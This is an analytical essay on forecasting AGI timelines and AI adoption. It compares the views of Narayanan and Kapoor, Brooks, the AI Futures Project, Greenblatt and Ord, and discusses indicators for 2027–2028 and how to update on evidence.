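In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, whose explosion was unmistakable and affected the war at once. They expect that no particular level of ability will mark AGI's arrival, and that the economy would not change suddenly if a company announced it.

They also argue that whether an AI meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter depends on the world as much as on the AI, because the definition refers to economically valuable work. In their example, AI can't do a medical researcher's job, however capable it is, if society does not let it run large experiments on people. On this view people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, after it had spread through the economy.

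The argument works well for economic effects but less well for effects that need only one user. An AI company can adopt its own system the day it is ready, without waiting for hospitals or law firms, and use it to build the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the limits on deploying AI lie outside the technology, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In 2025 they thought the field was "nowhere close" to that. METR's findings at Anthropic make that look overconfident, although AI there was still mostly an assistant.

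The estimate "over decades" is also hard to test. When the *AI 2027* team asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look much as it did in 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045, because they think the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make. They have one piece of evidence that technical progress is easier to predict than its effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo forecast the years to 2026, and they judge his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but his social ones mostly wrong. Kokotajlo himself conceded that the social predictions were mostly wrong.

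### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has been much more willing to give dates. On 1 January 2018 he published three tables of predictions, on self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He dated most of the predictions "no earlier than" a given year, some "by" a given year, and a few "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

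Brooks explains the reasoning behind such dates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026). A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping the world economy takes over 50 years of use at scale. Hype moves much faster, and he thinks people mistakenly expect the rest to keep up. If we count from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, his figures put widespread use of language models in about 2042 and a reshaped economy after 2072.

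His examples include Linux, which began in 1991 and which Microsoft adopted only in 2012, and self-driving cars, which he first saw presented in a 1987 talk. But he chose the examples himself and did not check whether adoption has become faster over time. When a reader suggested that it had, he replied that people always think their own time is different. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether adoption has sped up.

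In his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks judged that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers had found him pessimistic in 2018. He had predicted that AI's "next big thing" after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as that next big thing but admits he had no idea beforehand what it would be. He was also surprised that SpaceX increased launches of its Falcon 9 rocket by 38% a year for eight years.

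In July 2026 he settled seven more predictions early, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, leaving 19 open. He had predicted that electric cars would not make up 30% of American car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He had also predicted that no robot able to give elderly people several kinds of physical help would appear before 2028. He was wrong about space tourism, because regular weekly tourist flights to the edge of space will not begin by his deadline, the end of 2026.

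A "no earlier than" prediction is easier to get right than a date, because it counts as correct even if the event never happens. Brooks's record also depends on how he defines "driverless". He predicted that driverless taxis would not serve 50 large American cities before 2028, and made this harder to get right by counting services like Waymo's, in which remote staff can step in. He also predicted that no driverless taxi would carry people between arbitrary points in a major city before 2032. Waymo arguably does that in San Francisco already, but Brooks still lists the prediction as open, and elsewhere he cites the remote staff as a reason Waymo isn't truly driverless.

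Few of his open predictions concern AGI. He expects no AI with a continuing existence at the level of a mouse before 2030, no robot that seems as intelligent as a dog before 2048, and none that understands itself as a six-year-old does before 2050. His record so far mostly involves vehicles, robots and rockets. That record is good evidence that physical technologies arrive later than their makers promise, but weaker evidence about software that anyone with a computer can use.

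### How many firms use AI

For software, the best American evidence is a survey that the Census Bureau runs every two weeks on a representative sample of firms.

| Period | Question | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | In producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| February 2024 | The same | 5.4% |
| June 2025 | The same | About 9% |
| End of 2025 | In any business function | About 18% |
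| Early May 2026 | The same | 19.8% |

The first two figures come from Fortune (2024), and the third is approximate. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms said at the start of 2025 that they planned to use AI within six months, and adoption in June matched those plans. In November 2025 the bureau introduced a new question that also covers simple uses such as drafting emails, which accounts for part of the later jump to 18%.

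Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that adoption, as measured by the old question, rose by 68% in the year to September 2025. At that rate, adoption doubles about every 16 months, while METR's time horizons have been growing four times as fast. Adoption would have risen from 18% at the end of 2025 to about 21% by early May, slightly more than firms reported.

Adoption varies by firm size and industry. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it at 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and about 14% in retail. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 accounted for 32% of employment. None of these figures measures how much work AI does, because a firm counts as a user if one employee asked a chatbot to improve a letter.

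Surveys of individuals give higher numbers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such comparisons because people can try a chatbot without buying anything or changing how they work. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* has evidence for both views. By May 2026, 62% of people reported using generative AI, and nearly 90% of those used it every week. But only a quarter of users used it every day, or about 16% of everyone surveyed.

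### More code, fewer releases

AI has spread furthest in programming, so a delay between ability and output there is especially informative. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using records of when each one used AI tools. It compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers, before and after the adoption. METR's trials timed single tasks, whereas this design can follow the work through to a finished product.

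| Outcome | Increase with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Saved changes to code, with autocomplete | 40% |
| Saved changes, adding interactive agents | 140% |
| Saved changes, adding autonomous agents | 180% |
| Number of projects | 50% |
| Software releases | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps on four app marketplaces but no increase in total use. Total use can miss improvements, because a better app can replace an older one without anyone spending more time on their phone. Matching also can't rule out that some developers took up agents just before a busy period. Some of the extra code may lead to releases later.

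Their explanation is that people still do the parts of the work that hold up a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula, if both matter equally (an invented assumption), output is:

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the AI's contribution and H is the people's, both starting at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If A rises to 2.8, the 180% increase, and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited A would raise output by only 26%. The model reproduces the general pattern in the data.

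### The case for faster adoption

The same formula also supports the best argument against expecting slow adoption. If AI could also do the human part, and made both parts 2.8 times as productive, output would rise by 180% instead of 24%. So the evidence from today's tools may have little bearing on a system that can do a whole job. Firms have to reorganise work around a tool, but they already know how to take on a remote worker, and they could brief such a system by email and check its work in the same way. New companies could also start with AI workers and win customers from older ones that were slow to change.

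Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" of such drop-in replacements, because firms would still need to evaluate them carefully and fit them into existing work. They are surely right where the law requires a licensed person, or where one error can kill someone. Their argument is weaker for remote work that a customer can check easily. For that work, a firm might test an AI worker for a month and then run a thousand copies, which it can't do with a human recruit.

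AI companies' rapid revenue growth is another reason to expect faster change, since paying for AI is better evidence of use than having a free account. But a firm can spend heavily on AI before it gets much more done, as the programmers' results suggest.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. They report that it reassured corporate strategists who had begun to doubt their cautious plans. Wishful thinking can therefore lead people to predict late dates as well as early ones.

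### Early AGI and late transformation

A company could build AGI soon even if adoption takes decades. If it did so in 2029 and the economy took 30 years to reorganise around AGI, transformative effects would arrive in 2059. A developer who forecast AGI by 2030 and a sceptic who forecast no transformation before 2050 would both be right. Sam Altman said in 2024 that the world would mostly carry on as before after AGI, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

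Slow adoption therefore gives an earliest plausible date for transformative effects only if AI spreads about as slowly as earlier technologies did. It doesn't limit how soon a capable system could be built, but it does delay AGI if the definition of AGI includes those effects. Narayanan and Kapoor read OpenAI's charter this way, which would mean AGI can't arrive until society lets AI do the work.

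Slow adoption could still delay the laboratory system indirectly, by leaving developers with less money for computing power. Narayanan also argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing real tasks inside real organisations, as self-driving cars had to learn on roads. Ajeya Cotra challenged him in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, asking what would happen if AI became better at applying skills from areas where training data are easy to collect to other areas. In that case, a developer could train a capable AI travel agent or accountant mostly in its own data centre, and slow adoption would not hold the technology back.

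To learn more about the delay, Narayanan and Kapoor plan to develop their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a system that warns when agents become capable enough to transform work in a particular field. They say that crossing such a threshold would test their claims about barriers to adoption much more severely. If output in that field then rose sharply within a year or two, their forecast of decades would be hard to defend for that field. If output barely changed for ten years, developers could still have been right about when a capable system would arrive, but wrong about how soon it would matter to everyone else.

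## Comparing short and medium forecasts

When two forecasts clash, it is worth checking first that they concern the same event. A fair comparison takes five steps:

1. Match the milestone. If the forecasts concern different events, estimate how far apart those events are likely to be.
2. Separate capability from effect. A system that can do the work may exist for years before it changes the economy.
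3. State the conditions, such as an assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down.
4. Compare whole distributions, or at least the probabilities that both forecasters give for the same year.
5. Mark the date of each forecast, because forecasters in early 2026 had seen weaker models than forecasters in the autumn.

Forecasts are hard to compare when they use different milestones. The AI Futures Project forecasts when two kinds of AI will arrive. The first is an automated coder, which a leading AI company would rather keep using for software engineering than keep any of its human software engineers. The second is "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ryan Greenblatt adds a milestone between the two, parity in AI research and development (R&D). An AI company reaches parity when it would do better to fire everyone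 working on AI R&D than to go back to the AI of 2020.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt's medians for parity and TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart. Yet he expects TED-AI to follow parity by only about 1.75 years if parity comes before 2035. Part of the difference comes from that condition, but subtracting medians also exaggerates the delay. Suppose two milestones each have a constant yearly chance of arriving, with a median wait of four years for the first and two more for the second. The median wait for both is then about seven years instead of six, because either stage could take very long.

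The conditions a forecast assumes can matter as much. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project specified that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible, which its authors had not agreed on before. One of them, Brendan Halstead, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. Someone who accepts that estimate but sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay the automated coder beyond that date would put the chance at 45% (0.75 × 60%). A slowdown is no longer a remote possibility, since the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for one in September.

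The table applies the five steps to the main forecasts from 2026.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Capability or effect | Conditions | Median | Other probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April | Automated coder | Capability | Not settled at the time | Mid-2028 | |
| Lifland, April | Automated coder | Capability | Not settled at the time | Mid-2030 | |
| Halstead, August | Automated coder | Capability | As fast as technically feasible | Before 2030 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
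| Greenblatt, April | AI R&D parity | Capability | Mostly ignores aggressive slowdowns | Early 2031 | 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, April | TED-AI | Capability | Not settled at the time | About 2029 | |
| Greenblatt, April | TED-AI | Capability | Mostly ignores aggressive slowdowns | About mid-2034 | |
| Hassabis, October | AGI, definition unclear | Capability | None stated | None; late 2028 to late 2029 | |
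| Metaculus, July | "First general AI system" | Capability | None stated | October 2032 | |
| Ord, July | Transformative AI | Both | None stated | 2038 | 10% within 3 years, 90% within 100 |
| Expert panel, April–May | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Capability, at a limited price | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 | About 20% by 2039 without the condition |

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another author of *AI 2027*, made their forecasts of the same milestone in the same month, using the same model. Their medians are two years apart, a gap that better definitions can't remove. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt, who also follow the same evidence closely, are about five years apart on TED-AI.

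Toby Ord's median is nine years later than Kokotajlo's for TED-AI, but Ord is forecasting a harder milestone, a doubling of the rate of scientific progress. Assuming TED-AI would need two years to reach that milestone, about seven years of real disagreement remain. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has an even later median, and its conditions on price and agreement are unlikely to explain the 16 years between its median and Greenblatt's. The probabilities of arrival by a given year differ just as much. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance by early 2031, while the panel's probability for AGI doesn't reach 20% until 2039.

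Demis Hassabis's forecast is hard to compare with the others because it is unclear which definition of AGI he is using. If he still means the one he gave in January, which included Einstein's creativity and an athlete's body, he expects a harder milestone than Kokotajlo does at about the same time. If he means something looser, he may agree with several of the others.

### A short forecast from coding uplift

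In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project made coding uplift at AI companies its preferred basis for dating the automated coder. An uplift of 1 means that AI adds nothing, so the gain from AI is the uplift minus one. The simple version of the model assumes that this gain grows exponentially:

months to an automated coder = d × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Here U₀ is today's uplift, U₁ is the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder, and d is the gain's doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates are U₀ = 2, U₁ = 20 and d = 5. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

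Changing one estimate at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Today's uplift is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Today's uplift is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Today's uplift is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| The gain doubles every 10 months | 42 | February 2030 |
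| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The model's forecast depends least on the required uplift. This is its main advantage over METR's time horizons, because nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder. The forecast depends heavily on today's uplift, and the evidence on that conflicts. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4, while METR's follow-up trial with programmers gave 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. He also considered Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research work as a whole; the figure for coding alone should be higher.

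The doubling time has a weaker basis. Uplift in Anthropic's surveys was 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026, so the gain above 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought progress was slower.

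The paper argues that staff who exaggerate their uplift won't distort the doubling time much unless they exaggerate more each year. That is true if they overstate the gain (the uplift minus one) by a constant factor, but not if they overstate the whole uplift by a constant factor. METR's programmers overestimated theirs by about 50%, and dividing 1.25 by 1.5 to correct for this gives 0.83. The gain in 2025 would then be negative, and no number of doublings would raise it to 19. The two surveys also differ, since the first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean.

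The full model lets the doubling time shorten as AI takes over more coding tasks, and it allows for changes in the growth of computing power and in the number of researchers. It was also run with two other starting points, METR's time horizons and company revenue. Revenue at the leading AI company has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

All three versions gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, because he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results. The agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and Lifland had seen results from the simple version before he chose his inputs for uplift. The three versions also use the same model of how computing power and research improve AI, so a mistake in that model would affect all of them.

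Lifland and Halstead both use their own judgement to adjust the model's forecasts. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unknown errors and shortages of training data. When an earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, he said 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. Halstead found the model's probabilities of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 too confident, and reduced them to 60% and 80%.

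### Revisions since *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have changed their dates in both directions. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's schedule was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published it in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, both later than the year in the title.

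The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. METR later estimated that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 80% faster, which suggests that this correction may have been too large.

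Four months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the forecasts had moved part of the way back. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. With new results from METR, they shortened their estimates of the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

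That last change is a new judgement about what is enough, prompted by one impressive model, Claude Opus 4.6. It removes 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), which would take six months at his new rate and nine at his old one. A sizeable part of his revision therefore came from lowering the requirement, and the rest from faster measured progress.

The authors' medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier too. This put Kokotajlo's in about 2029, so his timeline went from barely medium at the start of the year to short. In August the group reported slightly shorter timelines again. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, did not influence that update.

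Wiblin also shortened his timeline by about a year over the first half of 2026, and thought this was typical of people who follow the evidence closely. He considered full automation of AI R&D imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028.

#### A delay that was partly a confusion

In early 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast of disaster. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the Guardian, the Washington Post and others had compared the authors' old mode, 2027, with a new median.

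This mistake can make a forecast seem to have moved later when nobody has changed their mind. If a reporter quoted the hypothetical forecaster's mode of 2029 in January and her median of 2032 in June, she would appear to have pushed her forecast back by three years. Some of the articles also attributed the date on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although the site was using Lifland's estimates.

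The authors accepted part of the blame, because they had not shown their old medians or new mode prominently. In 2025 they had moved their dates later, so the newspapers were right about the direction. But putting a date from the early part of one's distribution in the title makes this kind of report likely, even if the text explains the uncertainty.

#### Grading the scenario

The authors also estimate how fast real events are moving compared with the scenario in *AI 2027*. In April they put the pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and in August at 70–90%, depending on which measures they counted and how they combined them. The two estimates aren't fully comparable, because by August the authors had dropped some old predictions and begun to estimate uplift inside companies separately from uplift outside. The AI Futures Project expects an automated coder in mid-2027 if progress runs at 75%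 of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 if it runs at 60%.

The scenario's early-2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, held up well. The mid-2026 chapter did worse because it predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects and prioritise computing power, which does not seem to have happened. The largest numerical error, about how much the public cares about AI, matters for judging the scenario but has little bearing on how fast AI improves.

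A good grade so far is weak evidence that a forecast's later predictions will hold. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will speed up sharply once AI takes over research, so real progress would have to accelerate too to keep to 75% of the predicted pace. Its authors also grade the forecast themselves, though they publish their estimates in a spreadsheet that others can check.

### Greenblatt's update of April 2026

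Greenblatt had given Anthropic's forecast for early 2027 a 6% chance. By April 2026 he had raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI R&D by the end of 2028 from about 15% to about 26%. At that point, firing all the researchers would slow progress by only about 5%. His probability of parity by the end of 2028 is slightly higher, at 30%, because parity is easier to reach.

He changed his mind mainly because of how well models did on very large software tasks whose results are cheap and easy to check. He estimated that on 1 March the best public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks, as long as the tasks didn't require new ideas. That was about 20 times as long as their time horizon on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected it to be four times as long.

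Redwood Research's explanation is that AI can write its own tests and keep improving its work until it passes them. A bad decision along the way slows the project but rarely ruins it. Greenblatt tried this on two projects that would take a person 3 to 30 years, and the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a research problem where earlier work had left little room for improvement, it managed a few days to a little over a week of such work. It struggled to find good ideas and decide which ones to spend time on.

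A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* doubted that these results showed such long horizons, because a huge team of people could also rebuild a program by fixing one failed test at a time, even if each person worked for only a few days and knew little about the whole project. By that standard, the AI's horizon might be only days or a week. Greenblatt broadly agreed, but replied that AI that does well on short pieces of work could still speed up research a great deal.

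He was also cautious because AI's judgement was improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks, and most AI research needs either judgement or expensive experiments. He therefore expected very strong performance on checkable software tasks to speed up AI companies moderately before something else held them back. This explains how he could expect horizons of years or even decades on these tasks by the end of 2026 and still forecast parity for 2031.

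### What a year without AGI shows

Greenblatt's cumulative probabilities are easier to compare with other forecasts when converted to yearly hazards. The first two figures in the next table are assumptions chosen to lead up to his 30% estimate.

| Period | Chance of parity by the end | Chance in this period | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–December 2026 | 7% (assumed) | 7% | 7% over nine months |
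| 2027 | 19% (assumed) | 12% | 13% (12 / 93) |
| 2028 | 30% | 11% | 14% (11 / 81) |
| 2029 to early 2031 | 50% | 20% | About 14% a year |

On these figures, Greenblatt thinks parity is about equally likely to arrive in each year from 2027 to 2030 if it hasn't already, so he isn't predicting that 2028 will be decisive. If 2026 ends without parity and he learns nothing else, his estimate of the chance of parity by the end of 2028 falls from 30% to 25% (23 / 93).

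Waiting for AGI is a slow way to decide between forecasters. Suppose one gives a constant hazard of 20% a year from the start of 2027 and another gives 6%. Their medians are then early 2030 and early 2038, close to the dates that separate many short and medium forecasts. The chance that 2027 passes without AGI is 80% on the short view and 94% on the medium one. If it does pass, the odds in favour of the short view change by a factor of:

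0.80 / 0.94 = 0.85

Someone who initially found the two views equally credible should still give the short one 46% after one year without AGI, 42% after two and 38% after three. The odds on the short view take more than four years to halve. A sceptic who says on 1 January 2028 that the short forecast has been proved wrong would therefore be claiming far too much. But the short forecaster could also be wrong for years before the passage of time alone made it obvious. To learn faster, we need events before AGI on which the two views differ.

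### Indicators for 2027 and 2028

The next table gives four such indicators. Its values extend recent measurements at two speeds, and none of the forecasters has endorsed them. On the short view, the gain in coding uplift doubles every 5 months, time horizons double every 4 months, and the odds of success on research tasks keep multiplying at the same rate as between March and October 2026. On the medium view, the gain in uplift doubles every 12 months, time horizons double every 7 months, and the logarithm of the odds on research tasks rises half as fast as on the short view.

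The last indicator is AA-Briefcase, a test introduced in mid-2026 in which AI has to do a month of work in fields such as product management. Wiblin reports that the best model fully completed a task about 3% of the time. In the table, the assumed doubling time for these odds is four months on the short view, about the same as for OpenAI's research tasks, and one year on the medium view.

| Indicator | Latest value | End of 2027, short / medium | End of 2028, short / medium |
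|---|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift at a leading company | About 2 (Kokotajlo, August 2026) | 11 / 3.6 | Automated coder reached / 6 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.1 hours (May 2026) | 100 hours / 22 hours | 800 hours / 74 hours |
| OpenAI's agents on research tasks of four to eight hours, without help | 35% (October 2026) | 88% / 67% | 99% / 86% |
| AA-Briefcase, tasks fully completed | About 3% (mid-2026) | 40% / 8% | 85% / 15% |

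The first two indicators help estimate when the automated coder will arrive, but they are less useful for forecasting AGI. Ord could accept every short estimate for coding and still expect transformative AI in 2038, because he doubts that other abilities will arrive at the same time. AA-Briefcase is more relevant to his disagreement with Kokotajlo because it tests messier work than coding.

Suppose the short view gives a 70% chance that some model will fully complete a quarter of AA-Briefcase tasks by the end of 2027, and the medium view gives 20%. If no model does, the odds for the short view are multiplied by 0.375 (0.30 / 0.80), which is as much evidence against it as six years without AGI. If one does, the odds are multiplied by 3.5. Companies could train their models for this particular test, so an independent set of similar tasks would be more convincing. Multiplying the factors from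 several indicators as if they were unrelated would overstate the evidence, since one strong model could meet all of them at once.

Wiblin suggests that a more practical sign would be AI managers running a business at a profit. By mid-2026, an AI-run café in Stockholm had used up $16,000 of its $18,000 in two months, and the funds of an AI-run shop in San Francisco had fallen from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three, mostly because of rent. Many businesses run by people also fail, so a single loss is weak evidence. But if several AI-run shops competed successfully with shops run by people, Wiblin would take it as strong evidence that AI was close to doing whole jobs.

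The views also differ on cost. Ord has argued that longer tasks may become too expensive for AI. Wiblin cites a Redwood Research analysis that found that the cost of AI's successful work on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3% of the human cost, even as the tasks grew longer. Ord's argument for a slowdown will look stronger if that share climbs in 2027 and 2028, but one of the main reasons for expecting a slowdown will have failed if the share stays flat while tasks grow to weeks or months.

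Even a good set of indicators would leave some disagreements open. Wiblin names four that separate people who expect superintelligence in 2028 from those who expect it 15 or more years later:

- how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people
- whether current methods can produce abilities such as original insight
- how far training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks
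- how much research would speed up if AI replaced the researchers but computing power stayed scarce

Experiments inside AI companies could already say something about the third. The companies have published little on it.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord's advice to hold a broad distribution means that most people should not choose between the short and medium views. He argues in *Broad Timelines* that anyone who adopts a narrow range has to assume they see more clearly than many equally well-informed people.

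Uncertainty about which of the two hypothetical views is right widens a forecast. Someone who gives equal weight to the 20% and 6% hazards, each constant over time, has a median in mid-2032 and an 80% interval from autumn 2027 to about 2053, a range of about 26 years.

Ord concludes from this that a government should prepare for AI that arrives within a few years, when the government will be least ready, and also start projects that take a decade. Experts' uncertainty about the date doesn't justify planning only for the date a minister prefers. Ord compares the problem to that of a town near a volcano that might erupt next year or in ten years. The town needs an evacuation plan now, but it should also start building defences against the lava.

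Ord applies the same reasoning to careers. A book may take five years to have much influence, and he gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving sooner. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Critics reply that early AGI would be more dangerous and that work done now has more effect, so short timelines deserve more attention than their probability suggests. Ord agrees that they deserve some extra attention, but thinks people who already work on AI risk may give them too much.

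In July 2026 he listed fourteen mistakes that people make about timelines. The five steps are meant to catch several of them, such as quoting a single year without error bars or forecasting different things under the same name. Others concern the evidence. People extend a trend without knowing what level would count as AGI, treat the current benchmark as the last obstacle, or assume that AI research is mostly programming and small improvements, when it may need rare new ideas.

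Ord also points out that an AI system could be highly intelligent without being equally capable. A new superintelligent system might resemble a brilliant graduate who has never had a job. It could learn faster than anyone, but it would lack the experience and relationships that a chief executive builds up over decades. Ord guesses that this could delay senior-level performance by six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Many copies could shorten the delay by pooling what they learned, but they would still have to wait for events to happen before learning from them.

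Most of the fourteen mistakes lead people to expect AGI too soon, but sceptics also make some of them. A critic who dismisses every forecaster with a short timeline is ignoring dissenting experts, and an official who does nothing because the date is uncertain is in effect assuming that AGI will arrive late.

The main weakness of broad timelines is that forecasters can use them to excuse vagueness. Ord's definition includes AI becoming able to take over from humanity, and one reader objected that nobody could tell when that had happened. Ord replied that a precise milestone, such as replacing 99% of remote jobs, would require a second forecast of how that milestone relates to the dangers he cares about. His reply is reasonable, but such a wide range is even harder to check when the event is vague.

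A forecaster can be unsure when AGI will arrive and still make specific predictions about next year. If she thinks AGI could arrive in 2029 or 2060, she can say how likely each date is, what result she expects on AA-Briefcase by the end of 2027, and how the actual result would change her distribution. Greenblatt did this in November 2025, when he said how progress by June 2026 would change his estimate for powerful AI. Ord's broad distribution would be easier to test if he gave similar numbers.
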